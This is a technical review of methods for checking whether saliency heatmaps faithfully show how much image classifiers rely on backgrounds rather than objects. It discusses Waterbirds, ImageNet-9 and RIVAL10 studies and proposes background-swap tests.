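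Part of the drop in scores from the tag to the blur may come from SSIM, because the mask for a blurred background is mostly white and a dim heatmap scores poorly against it. But SSIM can't explain the whole drop, since the gradient scored 0.62 on the similar background-only mask for birds and dogs. The scores are also uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hands. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If those higher scores are right, the methods would seem to detect blur quite well.

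### Airplanes on the coast

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, rebuilt the experiment with birds and dogs using airplanes and cats. They pasted the airplanes onto coasts and the cats into bedrooms, trained a ResNet-18, and tested it on more combinations than the original study had reported:

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Airplanes on coasts, cats in bedrooms | 96.65% |
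| Cats on coasts, airplanes in bedrooms | 64.55% |
| Objects alone | 58.45% |
| Backgrounds alone | 90.10% |

For the second row, the order in which He and colleagues list the labels implies that they counted the background's class as correct, so "airplane" was the right answer for a cat on a coast. On that reading, the network chose the background's class in about 65% of the conflicts and the object's class in the other 35%, so it relied mainly but not entirely on the background.

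They compared integrated gradients with Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared, which adds SmoothGrad's noisy copies and squaring to integrated gradients. Measured by SSIM between the heatmap and a mask of the background, Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.81 and integrated gradients scored 0.25. In the test with birds and dogs, integrated gradients had the highest score on the background-only mask, and squaring had sharply lowered SmoothGrad's score. The methods and networks aren't identical across the two tests, but differences in how the two groups processed their heatmaps could also produce such a reversal.

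He and colleagues criticize integrated gradients for highlighting an airplane as well as the sky behind it. But the model followed the object in a third of the cases where object and background conflicted, so highlighting both could well be correct. They argue that the most important tenth of the pixels should still lie mostly in the background, which is reasonable for an average picture but needn't hold for every one.

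Their paper mainly introduces three "trend tests", which replace a single comparison with a series. They designed these because tests that delete the pixels a method ranks as most important had given absurd results. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, deleting a random tenth of the pixels lowered the network's confidence by 65 percentage points, more than deleting the tenth ranked highest by any of ten methods.

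The first trend test trains a network to give a certain answer whenever a small white square appears in the corner, and saves copies of the network during training. The square affects the answer more in later copies, so it should also take up more of the heatmap's brightest pixels. The score is the correlation between these two trends. The second test keeps the network fixed and gradually reveals the square. The third test uses no square and checks whether the heatmap changes most when the network's error changes most during training. This test is the weakest of the three, because a network can become more accurate without changing which pixels it uses.

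Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared also beat integrated gradients in the trend tests on the airplane-and-cat network, and He and colleagues take this agreement with SSIM as support for their tests. But with only two methods to rank, two unrelated tests would agree half the time by chance.

### Two networks, one set of pictures

The first trend test has an important advantage over the test with birds and dogs, because it applies the saliency method to networks that rely on the same region to different degrees. A simpler version needs only two networks. An experimenter would paste half of the birds and half of the dogs onto skies and the rest onto bamboo forests, then train both networks on the same pictures with different labels. One network would be trained with everything in front of a sky labeled "bird", and the other with labels determined by the animal.

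This setup resembles the pair of classifiers that BAM compares with the MCS, except that both networks here call a bird in the sky a "bird", for different reasons, so their heatmaps explain the same answer. Before computing any heatmaps, the experimenter would check that the first network calls a dog in the sky a "bird" and the second calls it a "dog".

The score would be the difference between the two networks in the background's share of the attribution, as in the MCR, for pictures on which the networks agree. Suppose the background covers 80% of a picture and a method gives it 85% of the attribution in the first network and 82% in the second. The difference of 3 points means the method barely distinguishes a network that uses the sky from one that uses the bird, although the 85% alone would look like a success. Training several pairs of networks would show whether so small a difference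 was due to chance, and a pair that differed in its use of blur would test whether the method works only for visible scenery.

The same pairs would improve the studies with people. Participants could see a picture, the answer "bird" and a heatmap, and guess which of the two networks the heatmap came from. The picture and the answer would be the same for both networks, so participants would need information from the heatmap to guess better than chance.

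## Waterbirds and the strength of the background correlation

In the tests with birds and dogs, the background matched the label in every training picture. Waterbirds lets an experimenter vary this, because the script that builds the dataset can give anywhere from 50% to 100% of the birds a matching background. The experimenter can then train a series of networks on the same birds, each of which should rely on the background more than the last. If a saliency method works, its heatmaps should shift from the bird to the background along the series, and the bird masks can be used to measure this shift. BAM's scene classifiers with different numbers of dogs were a similar graded test.

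### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually judge a Waterbirds classifier by its accuracy on the worst of the four groups, which are the combinations of bird and background:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{Acc}_g$$

High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% accuracy on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer explain that such averages usually weight each group by its share of the training set, where birds on mismatched backgrounds are rare.

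The differences in accuracy between the groups are good evidence that backgrounds affect a network's answers. Test birds are given backgrounds at random, so the landbirds on water are similar to those on land. If accuracy on landbirds is far lower on water, the water must be the cause. Water could make birds harder to see, but then accuracy on waterbirds should fall too. If landbirds do worse on water and waterbirds do better there, the network is treating water as a sign of a waterbird.

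The single worst number is harder to interpret. Sagawa and colleagues trained three networks on the same images in the ordinary way, changing only how closely each could fit the training set:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Until every training image was right | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |

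Results on Waterbirds vary between papers, even with similar training. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the standard dataset, Roder and Schweighofer report a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% and Chakraborty and colleagues report 76.8%, both with a 95% background correlation.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on things other than the background. Landbirds make up more than three-quarters of the training set, so a network may be biased towards predicting "landbird" in uncertain cases. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, trained a network that correctly classified 57.1% of landbirds on water but only 10.9% of waterbirds on land. A network that followed only the background would have scored close to zero on both. The 10.9% probably reflects a bias towards "landbird" as well as reliance on the background, and worst-group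 accuracy alone would not show this.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, name three factors that determine how much harm a correlation does: how strong it is, how easy the background is to recognise, and how easy the bird is to recognise. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the rare groups, then compared how well the two predicted the labels $Y$ of the worst group's images $X$:

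$$K = \log\frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted network})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{ordinary network})}$$

A high $K$ means the ordinary network lost a lot by learning the correlation. $K$ rose as Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation, but it also rose when they added noise to the birds and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. An experimenter can therefore change how much a network relies on the background without changing the correlation.

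### Heatmaps at different strengths

*Attention IoU* trained 20 ResNet-18s on each of several versions of Waterbirds, in which 50% to 100% of the birds had matching backgrounds. It tested all the networks on birds with randomly assigned backgrounds, made Grad-CAM heatmaps, and compared these with masks of the bird and of the background.

For each comparison, they rescale the heatmap and the mask so that each adds up to 1. Calling the results $\hat{M}_1$ and $\hat{M}_2$, the score is

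$$\text{Attention-IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\hat{M}_1)_{ij}(\hat{M}_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{(\hat{M}_1)_{ij}+(\hat{M}_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

This is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The averages at the two ends of the series were:

| | 50% matched | 100% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.10 |
| Score against the bird mask | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.42 ± 0.03 |

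As the correlation grew stronger, the heatmaps matched the bird less and the background more. The pattern was very similar for another convolutional network, EfficientNetV2-S, with 10 networks per version. From the weakest correlation to the strongest, worst-group accuracy fell by 74% and the bird score by 42%. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the two proportional falls match almost exactly.

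The scores are easier to understand as attribution shares. Suppose the bird covers 20% of the image and the heatmap is equally bright all over the bird and equally bright all over the background. The formula then gives:

| Bird's share of the heatmap | Score against the bird mask | Score against the background mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% (uniform heatmap) | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 35% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
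| 50% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, the drop from 0.72 to 0.42 corresponds to the bird's share of the heatmap falling from about 35% to 16%. Real heatmaps are uneven, which lowers the score for a given share, so the true shares were probably higher. The table also shows that the bird and background scores can't be compared. When 35% of the heatmap is on the bird, the bird's pixels are on average about twice as bright as the background's, but the background mask still gets the higher score.

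A method that highlighted the bird regardless of what the network had learned would have scored the same throughout the series. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Grad-CAM's average heatmap responds to what these networks learned. It didn't test other saliency methods, which might not respond this way.

A trend in averages also doesn't establish that individual heatmaps are right. For example, a network might rely on the background in half of the test images and on the bird in the other half. A saliency method that highlighted the background in exactly the wrong half would produce the same average as a perfect method.

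Part of the trend may also arise because the heatmaps appear to explain whichever class the network predicted. In an image of a woodpecker on a lake, the bird might support "landbird" almost exactly as much as the water supports "waterbird". If the bird's evidence is slightly stronger, the network predicts "landbird" and Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, highlights the woodpecker. If the water's evidence is slightly stronger, the network predicts "waterbird" and Grad-CAM highlights the lake. A tiny change in reliance on the background can therefore move the whole heatmap, and the resulting mistake also lowers the group's accuracy. The heatmaps would then agree somewhat with worst-group accuracy even if reliance changed much less than they suggest. Explaining the same class for every network would avoid this.

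The researchers used Waterbirds to validate their score, not to test Grad-CAM, so they took the heatmaps largely on trust. If the score had stayed flat, they couldn't have told whether the score or Grad-CAM was at fault. They then applied both to CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, and found no strong link between worst-group accuracy and mask score across 17 attributes. For example, the network that detected lipstick had fairly high worst-group accuracy, but its heatmaps matched the mouth poorly. The researchers suggest that the network was using other parts of the face that indicate gender. That may be true, but the explanation depends on the heatmaps being correct, and nobody had changed those parts of the face to see whether the network's answer changed.

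### Birds alone and backgrounds alone

An independent check has to change the image. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) did this for a classifier that divides each image into regions, scores the concepts it finds in each and adds up the regions' contributions. They made two versions of each of 1,000 Waterbirds test images. One kept only the regions that the classifier's preprocessing selected, which they treat as the foreground, and the other kept only the rest. They filled the missing part with the image's average colour and left the classifier's weights unchanged.

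| Test group | Full input | Foreground only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.6% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.5% | 78.1% | 30.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 77.0% | 84.1% | 34.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 98.2% | 89.3% | 97.3% |

Worst-group accuracy was 70.5% on the full input, 78.1% on the foreground and 30.3% on the background. Removing the background raised accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points where the background had been misleading and lowered it by about 9 points where it had been helpful, as one would expect if the classifier used both the birds and the backgrounds.

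However, the bird and background weren't cleanly separated. Without any background, landbirds from land scenes and landbirds from water scenes should be about equally easy to classify, but their accuracies still differ by 10.6 points, so some of the selected regions probably contained background. The background-only images also kept some trace of the bird. On land backgrounds, the classifier predicted "landbird" for 90.6% of the images that had contained a landbird, but for only 65.5% of those that had contained a waterbird. It may have used leftover parts of the bird or the outline of the hole. The masks supplied with the original bird photographs would have separated the two better, although an outline would remain.

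Eisenberg and colleagues call this a diagnostic rather than a benchmark, but a heatmap test needs a measurement of this kind. They tested the classifier's own explanations on ordinary bird photographs, by deleting the highest-scoring regions, and didn't compare those explanations with this measurement.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a similar test with the birds alone, which shows how much worst-group accuracy can miss. They compared an ordinary network with three whose last layer had been retrained to treat the four groups more equally, each using a different source of group labels.

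| Source of the group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average, full images | Average, birds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 76.8% | 98.1% | 44.2% |
| Known labels | 92.1% | 94.6% | 64.7% |
| Guessed from the network's features | 91.7% | 96.5% | 73.2% |
| Guessed from its heatmaps | 92.5% | 96.0% | 78.5% |

The three retrained networks are within a percentage point of one another on worst-group accuracy, but removing the background lowers their accuracy by 17.5 to 29.9 points. A network can therefore do well on every group and still depend on having a background. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar blank area rather than from the loss of land or water. One sign of this is that the ordinary network scores 44.2% without a background, while guessing between two classes would give 50%.

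### Heatmaps as evidence of a better classifier

Waterbirds heatmaps appear most often in papers about training methods meant to reduce reliance on the background. The usual evidence is a pair of heatmaps, one from the ordinary network highlighting the scenery and one from the improved network highlighting the bird. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) presents Grad-CAM heatmaps of this kind, for randomly selected test images, as a demonstration that the new method makes the network more robust. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) makes the same comparison and concludes that its improved networks use more relevant patterns. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for three training methods, with worst-group accuracies of 69.1%, 78.6% and 91.2%.

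*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) infers that the network relies on water from a single image of a misclassified landbird. Zhou, Bi and colleagues show one gradient map for each class, next to the low accuracies for birds on mismatched backgrounds. Each map adds up the gradients of 128 internal features instead of using the gradient of a class score, so it shows which pixels affect the network's internal representation. The final classifier may ignore many of those features.

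The heatmaps in *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) are less clear-cut and often highlight both the bird and the background. The network may have used both, or the heatmaps may have been imprecise. Replacing the background would help distinguish these possibilities.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) goes beyond inspecting images by eye. It gives each concept inside a network a bias score, finds the image patches that activate the concept most, and measures how much of those patches is background. This measurement can confirm that a concept with a high bias score responds to the background, but it doesn't test whether a heatmap for the network's final answer is correct.

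None of these papers appears to check whether its heatmaps are faithful to the model, even though the problem is well known. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that earlier work had already shown that visual inspection is not enough to judge this. In most of the papers, the evidence that the new network relies less on the background comes from the accuracies. The heatmaps look convincing because they agree with the accuracies, so they can't count as separate support for them. Roder and Schweighofer base their case for AutoBackSwap on accuracy, and it is no weaker for not relying on heatmaps.

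Chakraborty and colleagues come closest to an indirect test, because they use heatmaps to guess which group each image belongs to. Retraining on these guesses worked well, which suggests that the heatmaps contain some information about the groups. But a heatmap could reveal that a picture contains water without correctly showing how much the network used it.

These papers already have most of what a proper test would need. Those that compare an ordinary network with an improved one have two networks that rely on the background to different degrees, and Waterbirds has the masks. If they reported the background's average share of the attribution over the whole test set, for the same class in both networks, they would have something like BAM's model contrast score instead of only a pair of pictures.

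### A test with background swaps

A fuller test would measure reliance for each image and check whether the heatmaps put the networks in the same order. An experimenter could train ten networks at each of five correlation strengths, for example 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 100%. For each test image, the experimenter would then paste the bird onto 20 other backgrounds, half land and half water, and record the margin, here the "waterbird" score minus the "landbird" score. Let $B$ be the difference between the margin for the original image and the average margin for the 20 new ones, ignoring its sign. Keeping the background and pasting in 20 other birds, half of each type, gives the corresponding figure $O$ for the bird. The background's measured share of the effect is

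$$q = \frac{B}{B+O}$$

An attribution share also depends on both regions, so $q$ is a fairer comparison for it than $B$ alone. All the images in this comparison have a bird and a complete scene, so no network input contains a blank area.

The heatmaps should explain the margin too, so that a change in the predicted class alone can't move the highlight. For Grad-CAM, the experimenter can add the heatmap for the margin to the heatmap for its negative, since each discards the evidence that the other keeps.

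For each image, the last step is to rank the $n$ networks by $q$ and by the background's attribution share. If $d_m$ is the difference between network $m$'s two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here is an invented example with one image and five networks:

| Matched backgrounds in training | Measured share $q$ | Background's attribution share, method A | Background's attribution share, method B |
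|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 62% | 78% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 66% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.45 | 75% | 77% |
| 95% | 0.40 | 72% | 81% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 84% | 79% |

Method A puts all the networks in the right order, so its $\rho$ is 1. This includes the 90% network, which happened to rely on the background more than the 95% network did. Method B's shares hardly vary, and its $\rho$ is −0.1. As with TCAV's scores for the bathrooms, the right order doesn't guarantee the right size. Method A gives the background 62% of the heatmap in a network where the background accounts for a tenth of the effect.

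The experimenter should also compute $\rho$ separately for the ten networks trained at the same strength. They all had the same training images, so a method can rank them correctly only by responding to what each one learned. The networks would probably differ, because in *Attention IoU* worst-group accuracy at 100% had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the 20 networks. Adding noise to the birds or the backgrounds, as Bell and colleagues did, would create larger differences at the same strength.

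Finally, ranking the images within each network would test whether a method can pick out the images in which the background mattered most. The test would need to account for bird size, because a small bird leaves more background to highlight.

The swaps would take less computation than training the networks. With 1,000 test images, 40 altered versions of each and 50 networks, they require two million predictions. Training the 50 networks for just ten passes through Waterbirds' 4,795 training images would require about 2.4 million, each followed by a backward pass that takes more computation than the prediction itself.

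## Checking heatmaps on a classifier you did not train

Most of the tests so far require training a network on composites. You can't choose what a downloaded classifier learned, but you can still change the backgrounds in the images you give it. ImageNet-9 is useful for this because it has the same objects on several backgrounds, and a classifier trained on ImageNet can already recognise them.

ImageNet-9 itself provides very little evidence about heatmaps. The numbers in *Noise or Signal* all measure the networks' predictions. The paper also compares heatmaps on just two images for two networks, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on images with random backgrounds. The second network's heatmaps highlight more of the object, which fits its BG-gap of about zero, but two images are far too few to judge a saliency method.

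### Turning ImageNet-9 into a heatmap test

You can still use the images as a test by finding the photographs for which the classifier needed the background and checking whether their heatmaps give the background more weight.

1. Run the classifier on four versions of each test image: the original photograph, the object on a same-class background (MIXED-SAME), the object on a random background (MIXED-RAND) and the background alone (ONLY-BG-T).
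2. Keep the images that the classifier gets right in the first two versions. If it fails on a same-class background, the cutting and pasting may be to blame.
3. If the classifier then fails on the random background, put the image in the "background needed" group. If it succeeds there but fails on the background alone, put the image in the "object enough" group.
4. Leave out images that it gets right in all four versions. Either region was enough for these, so there is no correct ranking.
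5. Compute heatmaps for the original photographs and compare the background's average attribution share in the two groups.

A single random background may happen to be unusually misleading, so it is better to try several for each object.

The heatmap has to explain the same answer that the sorting used. ImageNet-9's "dog" class combines 116 of ImageNet's narrow classes, and a heatmap for "Labrador" might highlight whatever distinguishes Labradors from golden retrievers. One solution is to combine the narrow scores $S_k$ into a single score,

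$$S_{\text{dog}}(x)=\log\sum_{k\in\text{dog}}e^{S_k(x)}$$

and explain that. Its gradient is an average of the breeds' gradients, with the most weight on the breeds that the classifier considers most likely.

There should be enough images. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has a BG-gap of 6 points, so its predictions must change from right to wrong for at least 6% of the 4,050 test objects, or about 240. If attribution shares have a standard deviation of 20 points across images, their average over 240 images has a standard error of 1.3 points.

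Here are invented results for three saliency methods:

| | Background needed | Object enough | Difference (points) | Difference at equal object size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background's part of the image | 80% | 65% | 15 | 0 |
| Background's share, method A | 70% | 42% | 28 | 17 |
| Background's share, method B | 81% | 66% | 15 | 0 |
| Background's share, method C | 33% | 34% | −1 | −1 |

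Method C fails because it highlights the object whether or not the classifier needed the background. Method B also fails. Its heatmaps are nearly uniform, so the background gets a larger share in the first group only because the objects there are smaller. The difference disappears when we compare images with objects of the same size.

Size isn't the only difference between the groups. If leaves hide half of a bird, the classifier may need the background, and a method that simply highlights visible objects would also give the background a larger share. A second pretrained classifier helps here, because some images will need their background in one classifier but not in the other. The following shares are also invented:

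| | Only classifier 1 needs the background | Only classifier 2 needs the background |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, classifier 1 | 68% | 50% |
| Method A, classifier 2 | 55% | 61% |
| Method D, classifier 1 | 66% | 52% |
| Method D, classifier 2 | 65% | 51% |

Method A gives the background an average of 64.5% when the classifier needs it and 52.5% when it doesn't. Method D fails because both of its averages are 58.5%. Someone who tested only classifier 1 would have seen a 14-point difference and thought method D worked.

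### Noise on the object or the background

Nobody seems to have published this test, but Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) did something similar on a large scale in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, using noise instead of new backgrounds. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, and paid annotators outlined the object in each one. The team trained only a new final layer for the ten classes on pretrained ResNets and transformers, and all the networks were more than 90% accurate.

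They then added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, so RFS ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if noise on the object does more damage. Some invented examples:

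| Accuracy, noisy background | Accuracy, noisy object | RFS |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.20 |

The gap is 20 points in every row, but it counts for more in a network that noise rarely fools.

RFS differed widely between networks. ResNets with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, had the lowest RFS. SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, had the next lowest.

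Moayeri and colleagues also made Grad-CAM heatmaps, kept the pixels with at least half the maximum value, and measured how well these overlapped with the object. The average overlap was similar across networks, despite the large differences in RFS. They concluded that heatmaps may not show everything a network is sensitive to.

Grad-CAM may miss real differences in how much models rely on the background. The best evidence comes from the adversarially trained ResNets. They had the lowest RFS, and they and SimCLR lost the most accuracy when grey replaced the background. Two quite different changes to the background therefore hurt these ResNets unusually badly, even though their heatmaps matched the objects well.

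But noise sensitivity may also differ from what a heatmap is supposed to show, which is how the network reached its answer for the clean photograph. Noise next to a ship could disrupt the network's processing of the ship, even if the network didn't use the water in the clean photograph. The transformers' RFS also rose as the noise got stronger, so a single heatmap of the clean photograph can't match it at every noise level.

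The cut-off at half the maximum could also hide differences. Suppose an object covers 20% of the image and the heatmap has the value 1 everywhere on it. The background gets 62% of the attribution if its value is 0.4 and 29% if its value is 0.1, but after the cut-off both heatmaps overlap perfectly with the object. But the cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because Moayeri and colleagues also computed the object's share of the attribution without it and found no strong separation between the networks.

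The two measurements agreed better about classes. Background noise hurt the classification of ships and birds relatively more than that of most other classes. In the photographs where Grad-CAM favoured the object least, Moayeri and colleagues found highlights on the water around ships and on the twigs and feeders around birds. So Grad-CAM responds to backgrounds, but its average overlap with objects is a poor way to choose the network that relies on backgrounds least.

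Comparing individual images would be more informative. Moayeri and colleagues define an RFS for single images, using the probability of the right class instead of accuracy. The next step would be to correlate this score with the attribution share across the roughly 5,000 test images, then repeat the comparison with background swaps. If swaps also showed that the adversarially trained ResNets rely unusually heavily on backgrounds, their heatmaps would be hard to defend.

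### Transformers, CLIP and multimodal models

Researchers have measured background effects in many newer models. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, for example, mismatched backgrounds lowered the accuracy of all 35 models tested, including transformers and CLIP. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have swapped the backgrounds of individual images, measured how such models respond, and checked whether standard heatmaps rank object and background consistently with that response.

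*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), the study with 48 networks trained on versions of ImageNet-9, comes closest. It also includes 24 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. A network counts as relying on the background if it classifies the MIXED-SAME image correctly and the random background either changes its answer or lowers the probability of the true class by at least 0.20. This rule would also improve step 3 above, because it catches cases where the answer stays the same but the network becomes much less confident.

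Lei You then tested how well several scores identify these images. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen image with background reliance scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The main DECAF score, which tracks the difference in output as both composites gradually appear, reached 93%. The plain difference in output between the finished composites reached 96%, as expected, because the rule that defines background reliance uses nearly the same difference. These scores describe a pair of images and aren't heatmaps.

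A second comparison included SmoothGrad but was limited to pairs where swapping the background hardly changed the output. The task was to identify the pairs where other damage to the background would still have a large effect. SmoothGrad reached 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.8% for a DECAF score designed for this task. This is weak evidence that SmoothGrad contains some information about backgrounds, but it concerns hidden fragility rather than reliance.

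The same paper compares heatmaps with the measured effects of deleting smaller regions. For ImageNet photographs divided into 16 patches, the rank correlation between the patches' attributions and the effects of deleting them was 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for RISE, averaged over two convolutional networks and a transformer. In a separate test of a DINOv2 transformer with about a billion parameters, integrated gradients reached 0.22 and SmoothGrad 0.04. Ranking two large regions may be easier than ranking many small ones, but these correlations are too low to justify assuming that a heatmap ranks even two regions correctly.

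A method's good record on convolutional networks also doesn't help much in predicting how well it will work on a different kind of network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks didn't reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best on most transformers when the target was a box around the object, but tests with pixel-level masks showed that this was mostly because the box test was too easy. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), also found that a network's design affects the quality of its heatmaps.

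Researchers studying CLIP tend to assume that it uses the object in the image, which is what needs testing. For example, *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) treats a high score in the pointing game as evidence that its method finds the pixels important to CLIP, but this only follows if CLIP was using the object.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) use heatmaps to decide which of CLIP's mistakes come from the background. Their method groups similar patches, blocks the model from using each group in turn, and records how much worse the image then matches the text. If the heatmap mainly overlaps the background, they call the mistake background-driven.

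They also used an image-editing model to put each of 1,650 ImageNet photographs onto 20 kinds of background. The accuracy of a CLIP model with the ViT-B/16 architecture fell by 23.8 points to 52.2%, but they attributed only 15.6% of its mistakes to the background using their heatmaps. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the model got 47.8% of the edited images wrong and about half of those mistakes appeared only after the edit.

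The editing may have damaged some of the objects. The old background may also have helped the model distinguish the object from a similar one. Replacing it would then have caused the mistake even though the new background didn't support the wrong answer, so even a correct heatmap could be bright on the object. Agarwal and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor guide to background reliance, but by this reasoning, their heatmaps can also fail to show it. Their dataset has each object on 20 backgrounds, so they could test the label "background-driven" by checking whether those mistakes disappear on other backgrounds.

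They also conclude that models with smaller patches rely less on backgrounds. When they shrank the objects, the background accounted for 50.7% of mistakes in a model with large patches and 30.5% in one with small patches, both trained on the same data. But the large-patch model's heatmap has 8 by 8 cells, compared with 14 by 14 for the small-patch model. Coarser cells spread more of a small object's highlight onto the background, so some of the difference may come from the heatmaps.

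Another problem is that developers can train multimodal models, which take both images and text, to produce better-looking heatmaps. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded one that answers questions in words, Qwen2.5-VL, for placing more of its heatmap inside a box around the relevant part of the image. The share inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. Because the training rewarded the heatmap directly, this increase can't establish that the model relies more on that part. Changing the image inside and outside the box would be a better test.

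Image generators can act as classifiers. They add noise to an image, try to reconstruct it using each class name as a prompt, and choose the class with the smallest error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) maps these errors, finds more error on the background than on the object, and interprets this as a sign that the background dominates. But a large error doesn't influence the choice if it is equally large for every class. A map of the difference in error between the two leading classes would be closer to what a heatmap should show.

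As mentioned for transformers, a heatmap made from a late layer, such as Grad-CAM's, can also go wrong because information moves around inside the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran networks on pairs of images with and without a visual cue, such as a Waterbirds background. At one layer at a time, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the image without it. They then measured how much of the cue's effect disappeared:

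$$W_l=\frac{\text{score with cue}-\text{score after replacement at layer } l}{\text{score with cue}-\text{score without cue}}$$

If the score is 10 with the cue, 6 without it and 7 after the replacement, the replacement has removed three-quarters of the cue's effect. It removed much of the effect in earlier layers but often not in later ones, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations.

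*Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) found a related change in a small version of DINOv2. In the middle layers, context affected the internal values for background patches near an object more than those for distant patches, but by the last layer it affected the distant patches slightly more. So leaving out a strip around the object, which helps with coarse heatmaps, wouldn't solve this problem.

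You can use ImageNet-9 to check whether the background's influence has spread beyond the background locations by the layer that the heatmap uses. First, you run the classifier on the same object with a background from the same class and with one from a random class. Then you copy the classifier's internal values at the background locations in that layer from the second run into the first. If this changes the score much less than swapping the background in the image did, the influence has spread, and a low heatmap value at those locations doesn't mean that the background was unimportant.
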